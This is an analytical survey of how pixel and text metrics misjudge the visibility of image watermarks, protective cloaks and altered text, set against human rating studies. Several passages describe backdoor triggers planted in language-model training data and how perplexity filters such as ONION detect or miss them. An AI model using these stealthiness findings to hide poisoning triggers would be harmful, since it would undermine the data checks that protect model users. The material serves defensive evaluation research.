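Suppose a perturbation makes the brightness of a smooth sky vary in a slow wave, up to 4 steps above and below its original value, with 64 pixels from crest to crest. The mean squared error is 8 and the PSNR is 39.10 dB, the same as for random noise with that mean squared error. For the sky patch with variance 4, SSIM falls to 66.52 / 74.52 = 0.89 with the noise but stays above 0.99 with the wave, because SSIM's window is only 11 pixels wide and the wave is almost a constant shift in brightness within it. On a desktop screen,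 the wave would appear as broad bands with several times the contrast people need to detect such a pattern, while the noise would look like faint grain. SSIM therefore gives the higher score to the image with the more visible change, and PSNR scores the two equally.

Souček and colleagues report that hidden marks often remain visible as waves or blobs in flat areas, even after careful tuning. One of the tools they criticise was trained with four penalties intended to keep the mark invisible. They argue that many such penalties, including those based on mean squared error and LPIPS, can be low while the mark is very visible. Many tools also make the mark easier to see by computing it on a small copy of the picture and stretching it to full size. If the small copy is 256 pixels wide and the photograph 2,048, every feature of the mark becomes eight times as wide.

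These marks are also fainter than protective noise. The two tools in Kazempourradi and colleagues' comparison scored 39.4 and 42.1 dB, against about 34.5 dB for MMGuard, whose squared error is three to six times as large. This is only a rough guide because the perturbations have different shapes. Still, if developers who work mainly on invisibility struggle to hide weaker changes in a plain sky, a claim that noise of 8/255 is invisible there needs evidence from viewers.

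PSNR averages error over the whole picture, so it can miss a small blotch that people would notice. Suppose a tool brightens a 64-by-64-pixel square of sky by 8 steps, which is within the usual budget, in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The square covers one sixty-fourth of the picture, so the mean squared error is 1 and the PSNR is 48.13 dB. Changing every value in the picture by one step, up or down at random, gives the same score. Few people would notice the single steps, but many would see a pale square with sharp edges. SSIM would fall slightly along the square's border and hardly at all inside it.

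The program that blurred the text in street photographs scored so well for the same reason. Souček and colleagues warn of the same problem in their comparison chart, where small but very visible artifacts heavily skew the result for Video Seal, an earlier Meta model. A study could guard against this by reporting the score of the worst patch in each image as well as the average.

### Colour

Some developers use colour to explain away a poor score. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that alters a photograph of a person so that video generators cannot animate it convincingly. The tool works partly in the Lab colour system, which describes each pixel by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (a) and its position between blue and yellow (b). There it changes only a and b, so the colour shifts but the lightness does not. Vu and colleagues consider this less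 noticeable to people.

Among six methods with a budget of 16/255, Anti-I2V had the lowest SSIM (0.80, against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 dB), but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). Vu and colleagues argue that PSNR and SSIM exaggerate changes that viewers would barely see, because both metrics measure differences in red, green and blue values.

They measured visibility only with the three scores and did not ask any viewers, so they can't tell whether a change is visible or whether the metrics overrate a subtle one. The argument has some basis, since people see fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness, and JPEG files usually save space by storing colour at a lower resolution. But this applies only to fine detail, and a broad tint across a face is easy to see.

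Colour is also only half of Anti-I2V's method. Its second stage alters the picture's low-frequency components (broad, gradual patterns), which can also affect brightness. The algorithm as printed also removes fine detail within the same budget, which would lower SSIM for reasons unrelated to colour. A colour-difference formula such as CIEDE2000 would have been a simple first check on the argument, and a small forced-choice test would have been a better one.

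Ge and colleagues made the opposite complaint when they compared hidden codes: PSNR and SSIM penalise small colour shifts too little. Both complaints can be right, because the result depends on whether a program calculates the score in colour or in greyscale. If a tool adds 8 steps to the red value of every pixel and subtracts 4 from the green, the picture takes on a warm tint. Its PSNR is 33.87 dB in colour. In greyscale, the two changes cancel almost exactly (0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 = 0.04) and the PSNR is above 75 dB, so a study that reports the greyscale figure does not measure the tint.

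How much a viewer minds a tint depends on the picture too. Gowal and colleagues found that the choice of colour system matters most for black-and-white images and for images with few colours or low contrast. A slight tint that viewers would miss in a garden scene may be obvious in a black-and-white portrait, where any colour is out of place.

### Faces, artwork and generated pictures

LPIPS relies on networks trained on photographs and on people's judgements of photographs. Gowal and colleagues argue that any learned metric is biased towards the kind of image its developers used, and that no automatic score can replace human evaluation. The images that give them the most trouble include logos in a few uniform colours, slow gradients, abstract paintings, pixel art and sparse drawings. Such images are rare in the standard collections but common on the internet, so they matter for a system like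 SynthID, which has marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

Much of the work artists want to protect is on that list. Glaze limits its cloaks by LPIPS distance, so a given setting allows the same distance in an oil painting full of brushstrokes and in a comic panel with flat colours. The artists' answers support 0.05 as a reasonable setting on average, but someone who draws in flat colours would be wise to check their own cloaked pictures before relying on it.

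Even among photographs, images with similar LPIPS values can have different amounts of visible damage. Iqbal (2026), in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, tested hidden marks on 25 everyday scenes and 25 portraits. In two processed images with similar LPIPS values, the face was considerably distorted and the object much less so. Another selected face was still considerably distorted at an LPIPS of about 0.15. Iqbal concludes that LPIPS is useful for comparisons but should not be the only measure of visual quality.

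The evidence is weak because Iqbal inspected a few selected images without independent raters, and chose the pair based on how well the hidden mark had survived in them. The observation is still plausible, since changes are hard to hide on smooth skin and people are good at noticing when something is wrong with a face. It matters for protected data because portraits are among the pictures that owners most want to protect.

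### Scores as targets

A score that is reliable on ordinary distortions may become unreliable once a program optimises against it. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) showed this in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, using the human judgements that Zhang's group had collected to develop LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 items on which all five volunteers agreed about which distorted version was closer to the original, then altered that version very slightly, step by step, until the metric ranked it as more distant.

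Ghildyal and Liu fooled every metric they tested, including older formulas and newer neural networks, by making small changes to images. In one published example, the typical change was 2.1 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, a PSNR of about 41.7 dB, and they describe it as not visible. They also warped images slightly to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS. The warped images misled other metrics too, although the attack had not used those metrics' inner workings.

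The attack increases the LPIPS distance while the picture looks the same to people, so LPIPS can indicate a change that people don't see. A protection tool benefits from the opposite error, a low distance despite visible damage, which Ghildyal and Liu did not try to produce.

Pixel Seal addresses the reverse error more directly. Training a watermarking model to keep its mean squared error and LPIPS low rewards changes where those measures respond least, and Souček and colleagues found that this often produces waves or blobs. They therefore dropped both measures from training and instead used a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones. They also exaggerated the mark during training so that the discriminator could detect it more easily.

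The discriminator scores each image without comparing it to the original, so it favors images that look natural but does little to keep the mark imperceptible. Souček and colleagues acknowledge that the marked picture can differ significantly from the original. They consider this a minor issue for AI-generated images, whose viewers never see an unmarked version, but a major one for professional cameras. To limit the difference, they scale the whole mark down and apply the map of just-noticeable differences.

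Optimising against a score doesn't always make it unreliable. Two of the seven attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment were designed to do as much harm as possible within an LPIPS limit, and the correlation of 0.94 includes them. The reliability of LPIPS probably depends on how strongly a method optimises against it and whether the method can move its changes into flat areas. Still, a good score is weak evidence that an image looks unaltered if training minimised that score, as with MT-Mark's LPIPS.

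### Ranking settings of one method

Most of these failures arise when someone compares different kinds of alteration or different kinds of picture. If a developer changes only the strength of one method on the same images, the flat areas, patterns and colours stay roughly alike, so a worse score usually means a more visible change. This is consistent with the Glaze survey, in which artists became less willing to publish as the LPIPS limit rose.

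Between human studies, Gowal and colleagues at Google use PSNR and SSIM to check whether one candidate model improves on another, but people decide whether a mark is invisible. They prefer these simple formulas to learned metrics and treat them with what they call "extreme caution".

A developer of a protection tool can calibrate the score by showing viewers the same pictures protected at several strengths, finding the strength at which they begin to notice the change, and recording the score at that point. That score can then guide later versions of the same tool on similar pictures, without a new study for each small adjustment. Laidlaw and colleagues used their participants' answers to set small, medium and large strengths for all seven attacks, so that attacks with the same label were about equally noticeable. The pixel limits behind those labels differed between types of attack, so a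 threshold calibrated on one tool can't be assumed to hold for another.

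## How is the fluency of altered text scored?

Researchers most often report perplexity (PPL), which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Unlike PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which need the original image, perplexity needs only one text. Studies of protected text usually compute it for both the original and altered versions and compare the results. Many also report edit distance, BLEU, sentence-embedding similarity and the number of new grammar errors, which compare the two versions directly.

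### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprise of 3.0, and a token with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a surprise of 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

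T is the number of tokens and wₜ is the token at position t. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

The scoring model is usually GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is free and small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and using it makes results easier to compare with older ones. For TextCloak, Zhao and colleagues used the smallest version. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so specialised text such as a medical exam question can get a high perplexity even before anyone alters it.

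The same insertion raises perplexity more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose a question has 12 tokens with an average surprise of 3.0. The total is 36, and the perplexity is e³ = 20. If a protection tool inserts three tokens with a surprise of 10 each, the total rises to 66 over 15 tokens, the average to 4.4, and the perplexity to 81. If the tool inserts the same three tokens into a 100-token passage with the same initial average, the total rises from 300 to 330 over 103 tokens. The average is then 3.2 and the perplexity only 25, although a reader sees the same three odd words. Real insertions raise perplexity somewhat more than this, because they also make the next words harder to predict.

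The total added surprise is 30 in both cases, so it would be a fairer measure of what the tool did, but neither the MMGuard study nor the TextCloak study reports it.

Short texts are also at a disadvantage because a model has little context for the opening words, so their surprise tends to be high, and those words make up more of a short text. For this reason, *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for finding false statements in model answers, leaves out up to five tokens at the start of the question when it uses the question's words to set its scale. Five tokens are 42% of a 12-token question but only 5% of a 100-token passage.

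### Comparing one perplexity with another

Perplexity also depends on the scoring model, partly because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits the 12-token question into 18 tokens with the same total surprise of 36. The average surprise per token is then 2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4 instead of 20, although both models give the whole question the same probability. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model scores text in a script that was absent from its training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into pieces as small as single bytes (an English letter takes one byte), and the larger token count lowers the perplexity even though the model has not learned the language.

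One remedy is to divide the total surprise by the number of bytes, as *zip2zip* (2025) does to compare models with different tokenizers. In the example, both models then score exp(36/60) = 1.82. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces the search for a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer back to Claude Shannon, who measured English in bits per letter in 1951. It also cites the developers of Paloma, a test suite for language models, who warn that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for different vocabularies. Dividing by bytes also doesn't correct for differences in training data.

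A perplexity value therefore means little unless it is compared with another from the same scoring model on the same texts. The clean questions in the MMGuard study average 39.12 and the clean texts in the TextCloak study average 17.8, but this doesn't mean MMGuard's questions are less fluent. TextCloak's test sets include reading passages, which are much longer than a typical question about a photograph, and Zhao and colleagues do not name the model that scored MMGuard's questions. Comparisons within each study are more useful. MMGuard's trigger raises the average from 39.12 to about 90, while TextCloak's rewriting lowers it from 17.8 to 11.4.

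### Edit distance, BLEU, embeddings and grammar errors

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in characters or words. In the earlier question about a bicycle lane to the right of the van, adding the stray words "orchard" and "ledger" gives an edit distance of 2 words or 15 characters, including the added spaces. Edit distance doesn't measure the effect of a change. Replacing "right" with "left" has an edit distance of only 1 word or 4 characters, but it can change the correct answer from yes to no.

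An edit distance is hard to interpret without its unit. The MMGuard study reports an edit distance of 5.57 for a version that alters only the text and 29 to 37 for the versions that also perturb the image, but it doesn't state the unit. If the unit is characters, 5.57 is about one short word and the larger values are about five words. Perplexity is around 90 for all of these versions, despite the difference in edit distance.

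BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares a program's output with a human translation. For protected text, it measures the share of the altered version's word sequences that also occur in the original. This share is calculated separately for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, reduced if the altered text is shorter than the original. Identical texts of at least four words score 1.

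For the question with "orchard" and "ledger", 11 of 13 single words, 9 of 12 pairs, 7 of 11 triples and 5 of 10 runs of four match the original, giving a BLEU of 0.67. Replacing "right" with "left" can reverse the answer, yet it scores slightly higher, at 0.70. A good paraphrase also scores low because it shares few word sequences with the original. MMGuard's average BLEU is 0.93, probably because many of the test questions come with answer options or background text that the trigger leaves intact.

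Sentence embeddings are meant to capture meaning. A network such as SBERT turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and it places texts with similar meanings close together. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. Unlike with BLEU, a faithful paraphrase can score well, but so can a text with nonsense in it. In the TextCloak study, adding five random tokens to the end of each text left the average similarity at 0.97, slightly above the 0.95 for TextCloak's fluent rewrites. Adding random tokens at the beginning gave 0.91.

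Changing a single decisive word or number, such as "right" to "left", usually moves an embedding very little because the rest of the sentence is the same. The SBERT version that Zhao and colleagues used for TextCloak also reads only the first 256 word pieces by default. In a reading-comprehension item, the question comes after the passage, so if the passage is long, SBERT may miss any change to the question.

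The count of new grammar errors is the number of errors that an automatic checker finds in the altered text, minus the number it finds in the original. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), which uses such a checker on the replies of tampered models, calls the count a coarse but interpretable signal. Checkers look for known patterns, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, so they can overlook a correctly spelled noun in the wrong place. They can also miss a grammatical rewrite that changes the meaning. The count can also mislead owners who write in dialect or slang, because a rewrite that tidies up their writing has fewer flagged errors than the original and so scores better.

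### How perplexity became a measure of stealth

Researchers in this field first used perplexity to detect altered text. In a backdoor attack, someone alters a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose. Tang and colleagues proposed ownership marks for datasets that use the same mechanism. Early attacks on text inserted rare strings such as "cf" or "mn" as triggers.

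Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, argued that the trigger words inserted by attackers damage a sentence's fluency and that removing them should restore it. Their program computes the sentence's perplexity with GPT-2, then deletes each word in turn and computes it again. A word's suspicion score is the drop in perplexity when that word is missing. The program deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining sentence to the model being protected. Averaged over five attacks and three datasets, this cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and the models' accuracy on normal text by about 1 point.

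The filter also deleted many harmless words. In a test on film reviews, it caught 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it deleted were triggers, and the rest were mostly rare words. In one normal review, "soccer" had a suspicion score of 86.90, while the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a doctored review.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, used the filter to evaluate the attacks themselves. They objected that researchers judged attacks by their success rate and the model's accuracy on clean text, but ignored whether anyone would notice the trigger. Their metric, detection success rate, is the share of doctored texts in which the trigger is among the words whose deletion lowers perplexity most.

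Yang and colleagues also worked out when deletion helps. They proved an upper limit on the perplexity after a deletion, for a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The limit is low when the deleted word is rare and its two neighbours often appear side by side, as with a stray word in an ordinary phrase. The deleted word affects the limit less as the text gets longer. The test does not detect an entire inserted sentence, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence does not make the rest more predictable.

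Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), proposed measuring stealthiness by the average increase in perplexity and in grammar errors. They also measured whether the meaning survives, using the similarity of embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, an alternative to SBERT. Their results for four kinds of alteration to film-review sentences show how far the scores can disagree.

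| Alteration | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity to the original (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words inserted | +413.32 | +0.74 | 92.97 |
| A complete sentence inserted | −142.00 | +0.04 | 83.78 |
| Rewritten with a fixed sentence structure | −167.31 | +0.71 | 66.49 |
| Rewritten in another style | +227.68 | −2.61 | 59.42 |

The inserted sentence lowers perplexity because its words are easy to predict, which brings down the average surprise. Adding eight tokens with a surprise of 1.5 each to the 12-token question from the earlier example lowers the perplexity from 20 to 11. Rare words get the worst perplexity but the best similarity, since they leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

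Cui and colleagues saw the effect of length again when they used POR, an attack that inserts trigger words, on datasets with very different text lengths.

| Dataset | Average length | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HSOL (toxic posts) | 14 | 2,595.86 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 19 | 215.04 |
| AG's News (news items) | 38 | 7.30 |
| LingSpam (emails) | 695 | 0.45 |

Length alone cannot explain a rise of 2,596. Adding three tokens with a surprise of 10 to a 14-token text would raise its perplexity only from 20 to 69. Some of the toxic posts were probably hard for the scoring model to predict even before they were altered, and because perplexity is an exponential, a few such texts can dominate the average. The median rise, or the average change in log perplexity, would be less sensitive to them.

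Length also weakens perplexity filters, which discard texts that score above a threshold. The 100-token passage with three inserted tokens has a perplexity of 25, well within the range of ordinary writing. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which deals with doctored documents in a search collection, found that scoring whole texts did not work. Its method splits each text into two chunks and compares both the difference between their perplexities and the higher of the two with thresholds taken from clean texts. If all three inserted tokens fall into one half of the passage, that half has a perplexity of 30 and the other half 20.

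The TextCloak and MMGuard experiments include paraphrasing and routine text clean-up, but no perplexity-based filter. ONION is designed to detect isolated words like MMGuard's, so a scraper could probably use it to delete many of them, though it would also delete some ordinary rare words. A filter that discards texts with high perplexity would keep most of TextCloak's rewrites.

The word-deletion test is still in use, and *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes it as a way to look for ownership marks in program code. Cui and colleagues' three scores also remain common in research on backdoors, and *BhashaGuard* (2026) reports all of them for doctored Hindi text. For protected data, the measures vary by study. The MMGuard study reports perplexity, edit distance and BLEU, while the TextCloak study reports perplexity and SBERT similarity. Both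 add ratings by people and LLM judges.

### TextCloak's naturalness score

TextCloak uses perplexity during training as well as in the final evaluation. The program that trains the rewriter calculates a naturalness score for each batch of b rewritten texts:

naturalness = (1/b) · Σᵢ min{ 1, PPL(uᵢ) / PPL(ũᵢ) }

Here uᵢ is the original question followed by its answer, and ũᵢ is the rewritten question followed by the same answer. If a rewrite raises perplexity from 20 to 25, its ratio is 0.8. The training program subtracts from the reward only when the batch's average ratio is below 0.9, which for a single text corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 11%. The penalty equals the shortfall, so an average of 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.1. The total reward can still rise if the rewrites damage the stand-in model enough to outweigh the penalty.

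The cap limits a rewrite that is more predictable than the original to a score of 1. Without it, a very predictable rewrite could offset a garbled one in the average. Two texts with ratios of 2.0 and 0.2 would average 1.1 and pass, but with the cap they average 0.6 and fail. A poor rewrite can still pass, though, because the threshold applies to the average. In a batch of eight, seven unchanged texts and one with a ratio of 0.25, like the question whose perplexity rose from 20 to 81, average 0.906 and pass.

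The cap also means that the rewriter gains nothing by pushing perplexity below the original's level, yet TextCloak's protected texts are well below it. This is probably because a language model wrote them, and language models tend to choose predictable words. When Zhao and colleagues used the rewriter as a paraphraser before training it, its texts had a perplexity of 9.6, against 12.4 for the trained version on the same three datasets. Training without the naturalness penalty gave 11.5, so the penalty does not explain the low perplexity.

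The score does not penalize a fall in perplexity, however large, though readers may not find it harmless. The only check on such a fall is the penalty for drifting from the original meaning, which is measured by SBERT similarity with the same 0.9 threshold. When Zhao and colleagues removed that penalty, perplexity dropped to 7.1, which would count as an improvement by itself, but similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.48.

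Scoring the question and answer together dilutes the effect of a bad rewrite. The 12-token question with three inserted tokens has a ratio of 0.25 on its own. If 60 unchanged tokens with an average surprise of 3.0 follow it, the ratio is 0.76, and with 200 unchanged tokens it is 0.91, which passes. Texts in the programming set end with a complete reference solution, so their scores depend heavily on tokens the rewriter cannot change. Multiple-choice items also contain unchanged answer options, though their answers add only a few more tokens.

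Rewriting the question can also change the answer's surprise, because the model predicts the answer from the question. If a rewrite lowers the average surprise of a ten-token answer from 3 to 1, the total falls by 20, enough to offset two inserted tokens with a surprise of 10 each. A question that gives away part of its answer can therefore get a higher naturalness score. TextCloak instructs its rewriter not to include such hints, but the naturalness formula does not penalise them.

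## Does low perplexity mean that a reader finds the text natural?

A large jump in perplexity usually means that an altered text contains something a reader will find odd. Low perplexity is much weaker evidence that the text reads well, because the text can still contain an obviously foreign phrase or lack the facts that made it worth reading. In both the MMGuard and TextCloak studies, three people and three LLM judges also rated samples of the texts, so perplexity can be compared with their ratings.

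### MMGuard's triggers

In the MMGuard study, the raters gave each text a naturalness score from 1 to 3.

| Version | Perplexity | Edit distance | BLEU | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 39.12 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| Trigger in the text, image untouched | 89.72 | 5.57 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| Trigger and image noise, no steering of attention | 89.24 | 29.48 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| MMGuard, BPH | 91.91 | 36.29 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
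| MMGuard, CRS | 88.28 | 29.70 | 0.93 | 1.99 |

MMGuard steers a model's attention in two ways, BPH and CRS. BPH draws it toward the trigger and the perturbed patches, while CRS only pushes it away from where it would go on the clean item.

The version that alters only the text scores better than BPH on all three automatic measures, with lower perplexity, a smaller edit distance and a higher BLEU. But raters scored BPH 0.67 points higher on a scale that spans only two points. CRS and the version without steering have the same BLEU, and their perplexities and edit distances differ by about 1%, but raters scored CRS 0.63 points higher for naturalness.

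The wording of the rating scale may explain this. A text gets a 1 if it contains clearly random, code-like or gibberish tokens, and a 2 if it stays understandable but contains unusual wording or inserted recognisable words. A trigger made of dictionary words closely fits the description of a 2, and with averages of 2.00 and 1.99, nearly every rating was probably a 2. Zhao and colleagues restrict MMGuard's triggers to alphabetic words, but they don't state whether the simpler versions in the comparison had the same restriction. If those versions could also use fragments of words, that could explain their lower ratings. A language model may assign similar probabilities to "ledger" and a fragment such as "ertz" in the middle of a question, while a reader tolerates "ledger" more easily.

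Perplexity separated the clean questions from the altered ones, but it varied by only 4% among the four altered versions, while their ratings covered a third of the scale. Four averages are also limited evidence, and neither the MMGuard study nor the TextCloak study publishes perplexity and ratings for each item, which would allow a more direct test.

### One odd word

Perplexity depends on the average surprise of all the tokens, so it can miss a single jarring word that a reader would notice. Suppose two questions have 12 tokens each. In one, every token has a surprise of 3.5. In the other, 11 tokens have an average surprise of 2.86 and the remaining one has 10.5. Both have a total surprise of 42 and therefore a perplexity of 33, but the first reads a little stiffly throughout, while the second reads smoothly until one word stops the reader. The highest surprise in each text, 3.5 against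 10.5, would distinguish them, but it would also flag legitimate rare words, as the word-deletion filter ONION did with "soccer".

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured how well people notice changes to single words. They tested nine methods that replace words in a text so that a classifier mislabels it. In an online questionnaire, 378 adults read film and service reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five untouched reviews, one at a time, and decided whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.

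Participants chose "computer-altered" for 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones. Even with the least conspicuous method, they suspected 46.5% of the altered reviews, more than twice the rate for untouched text. In the reviews they suspected, participants found 45.3% of the replaced words without knowing how many there were. They found 52.4% in a later part of the questionnaire that gave the exact number.

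Readers who expect manipulation suspect it in about one ordinary review in five, so a protection tool whose output drew suspicion 21% of the time would be doing as well as possible. A suspicion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rate for clean text.

Participants suspected that a computer had altered 25.5% of the altered reviews they rated "very clear" and 86.8% of those they rated "not clear". They were also more suspicious of reviews with more replaced words. Participants with professional-level English were better at spotting altered reviews than the other two groups, one of which consisted of native speakers (64.6% against 54.8% and 57.0%).

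Automatic grammar checking was a poor substitute for these readers. Participants saw grammar errors in 38.9% of the altered reviews, while the checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammar errors did not make readers more suspicious, but this result is uncertain because it depends on what "yes" means in the published table. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules. If "yes" is the answer to that question, readers suspected 73.0% of the reviews they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of the others, which is the opposite of the reported result.

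The study covered only replaced words and reviews, so the percentages don't carry over to triggers inserted into exam questions.

### Ten ways to alter a film review

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compares automatic scores with human judgement on sentences from film reviews. It studies backdoor attacks, where the attacker wants people checking the training data to miss the trigger. An owner who puts ownership marks in a dataset also wants people checking the data to miss them.

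Seven students, all native English speakers, compared 20 original reviews with ten altered versions each. They rated each version from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the original in grammar and style, which You and Lowd use as a rating of subtlety. The students also read pages that mixed ten altered reviews with ten untouched ones and picked out those that stood out. The share of altered reviews they did not pick, counted over all seven students' votes, measures how invisible the alteration is.

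The automatic scores include ParaScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a paraphrase is to its original, and the change in perplexity under GPT-2. Five of the ten versions come from older attacks. You and Lowd made the other five by asking a language model to rewrite the review with a single stylistic feature, such as internet slang.

| Alteration | Change in perplexity | ParaScore | Subtlety (1–5) | Share missed |
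|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase inserted | −123.2 | 0.939 | 2.84 | 22.1% |
| Biblical style | −270.7 | 0.883 | 2.19 | 36.4% |
| Fixed sentence structure | −196.5 | 0.911 | 2.69 | 37.9% |
| One feature: old-fashioned words | −257.2 | 0.896 | 2.47 | 45.0% |
| Style of a tweet | −244.7 | 0.884 | 2.81 | 54.3% |
| One feature: short, choppy sentences | −194.8 | 0.917 | 3.31 | 64.3% |
| One feature: internet slang | −142.8 | 0.906 | 2.92 | 64.3% |
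| One feature: emphasis on 3D visuals | −306.7 | 0.898 | 3.02 | 72.1% |
| One feature: conversational tone | −289.9 | 0.905 | 3.63 | 76.4% |
| Plain paraphrase | −266.9 | 0.913 | 3.70 | 93.6% |

Perplexity fell in all ten cases, so by the usual interpretation every alteration made the reviews more natural, including the inserted phrase that turned one review into "routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else". The students noticed the inserted phrase 78% of the time. It also has the best ParaScore, because it leaves every word of the original in place.

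The biblical style and the plain paraphrase lowered perplexity by almost the same amount (270.7 and 266.9), but the students missed 36.4% of the biblical reviews and 93.6% of the plain ones. Language models are trained on a great deal of scripture, so "and it came to pass" is easy for them to predict, but a reader doesn't expect it in a film review.

Rank correlations across the ten versions give a rough overall comparison of the measures. The students' subtlety ratings correlate at 0.85 with the share of reviews they missed, so the two human measures largely agree. ParaScore correlates at 0.54 with the subtlety ratings but only 0.09 with the share missed. The fall in perplexity correlates at 0.14 with the subtlety ratings and about 0.5 with the share missed. The latter correlation is in the expected direction, but with only ten versions, one that large arises by chance fairly often. You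 and Lowd conclude that automatic scores should not be the only test of whether a text is natural or an attack is stealthy.

ParaScore also failed to reflect a loss of meaning. The method that forces reviews into a fixed sentence structure turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there." The method's ParaScore of 0.911 is the fourth highest of the ten, but the students gave it the lowest rating for keeping the meaning (2.10 out of 5).

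Some of the disagreement may come from formatting. The film-review dataset stores its text in lower case with spaces around the punctuation. For the main experiments, You and Lowd put the machine-written versions into the same format, but they corrected the capitals and spacing before showing the texts to the students, so GPT-2 probably scored text that looked different from what the students read. The students had also learned what altered reviews look like from two earlier tasks, so an ordinary visitor to a website would probably miss more altered reviews.

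The change in perplexity varied even more between datasets. Inserting a phrase into news items raised perplexity by 30.3, though the same kind of insertion had lowered it for film reviews. In a collection of blog posts, every alteration lowered average perplexity by between 21,860 and 22,020. The untouched posts must therefore have had an average above 22,000, presumably because a few of them were nearly impossible for GPT-2 to predict. The differences between alterations are negligible compared with that average.

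### Predictable text with the content missing

The TextCloak study contains the clearest example of damaged text with low perplexity. When Zhao and colleagues trained the rewriter without the penalty for changing the meaning, perplexity fell to 7.1, but SBERT similarity to the original halved to 0.48. When they also removed the reward for harming the stand-in model, perplexity was 7.7 and similarity was 0.64.

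Ranked by perplexity alone, these two would be the best of the eight versions of the rewriter in that comparison. Dropping both the meaning and naturalness penalties gave a similarity of 0.12, which means the rewrites had almost nothing to do with the originals. Their perplexity was 20.0, not far above the 17.8 for clean text across all six datasets.

Zhao and colleagues don't publish examples of these rewrites, but there are two likely ways for text to become more predictable as it loses content.

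The facts in a question are usually its least predictable words. A model can't predict the 84 in "a train covers 84 km in 1.5 hours" from the words before it. Suppose a 12-token question has nine ordinary tokens with a surprise of 2 each and three tokens that carry the data with a surprise of 6 each. The total is 36, the average 3.0 and the perplexity 20. Replacing the data with vague words such as "some distance", which also have a surprise of 2 each, makes the question read smoothly but leaves it impossible to answer. The total falls to 24, the average to 2.0 and the perplexity to 7.4.

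Repetition has a similar effect, because a model easily predicts a phrase that has already occurred. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), which deals with texts that explain a model's predictions to people, lists this among the known faults of perplexity, along with its sensitivity to punctuation and length. Its remedy is to combine perplexity with variety of wording:

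Fluency-Diversity Rate = (Dist₂)² / ln(PPL)

Dist₂ is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct, and ln(PPL) is the average surprise. A higher score is better. If 95% of the pairs in the original train question are distinct, it scores 0.95² / 3.0 = 0.30. A repetitive text with a perplexity of 7.4 and only 60% distinct pairs scores lower, at 0.60² / 2.0 = 0.18. But the train question without its numbers still has varied wording and scores 0.95² / 2.0 = 0.45, better than the original. Only comparing the content of the two versions can reveal that information is missing.

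Zhao and colleagues suggest fluency-aware training for future versions of MMGuard's triggers. If that means adding perplexity to the search, the search may find words that have high probability under GPT-2 but seem unnatural to readers. Similarly, optimizing for image scores left visible blotches in flat areas.

### Smoother than people write

People don't choose the most probable word each time, because they write to tell readers something new and have habits and preferences of their own. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) measured the resulting perplexity gap between human-written text and the output of models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style. The human text has a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69. The output of two small models, BART-base and BART-large, came close at 26.69 and 27.15, while the larger Mistral-7B's output scored 9.03. The paper concludes that lower perplexity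 is not always better and that Mistral's output is over-smooth, but notes that more stereotyped grammar, rather than real unnaturalness, may explain part of the gap.

TextCloak's rewrites are also more predictable than the originals, but this didn't seem to bother the raters. They scored 20 items from each of the six datasets on a scale of 1 to 3 for fluency (the quality of the language) and stealthiness (the absence of any sign of manipulation). The comparison included two older protection methods: Textual UE, which replaces words, and MEM-5, which inserts a five-token trigger.

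| Text | Perplexity | Fluency | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCloak | 11.4 | 2.94 | 2.82 |
| Clean | 17.8 | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| Textual UE | 21.9 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| MEM-5 | 31.7 | 1.57 | 1.35 |

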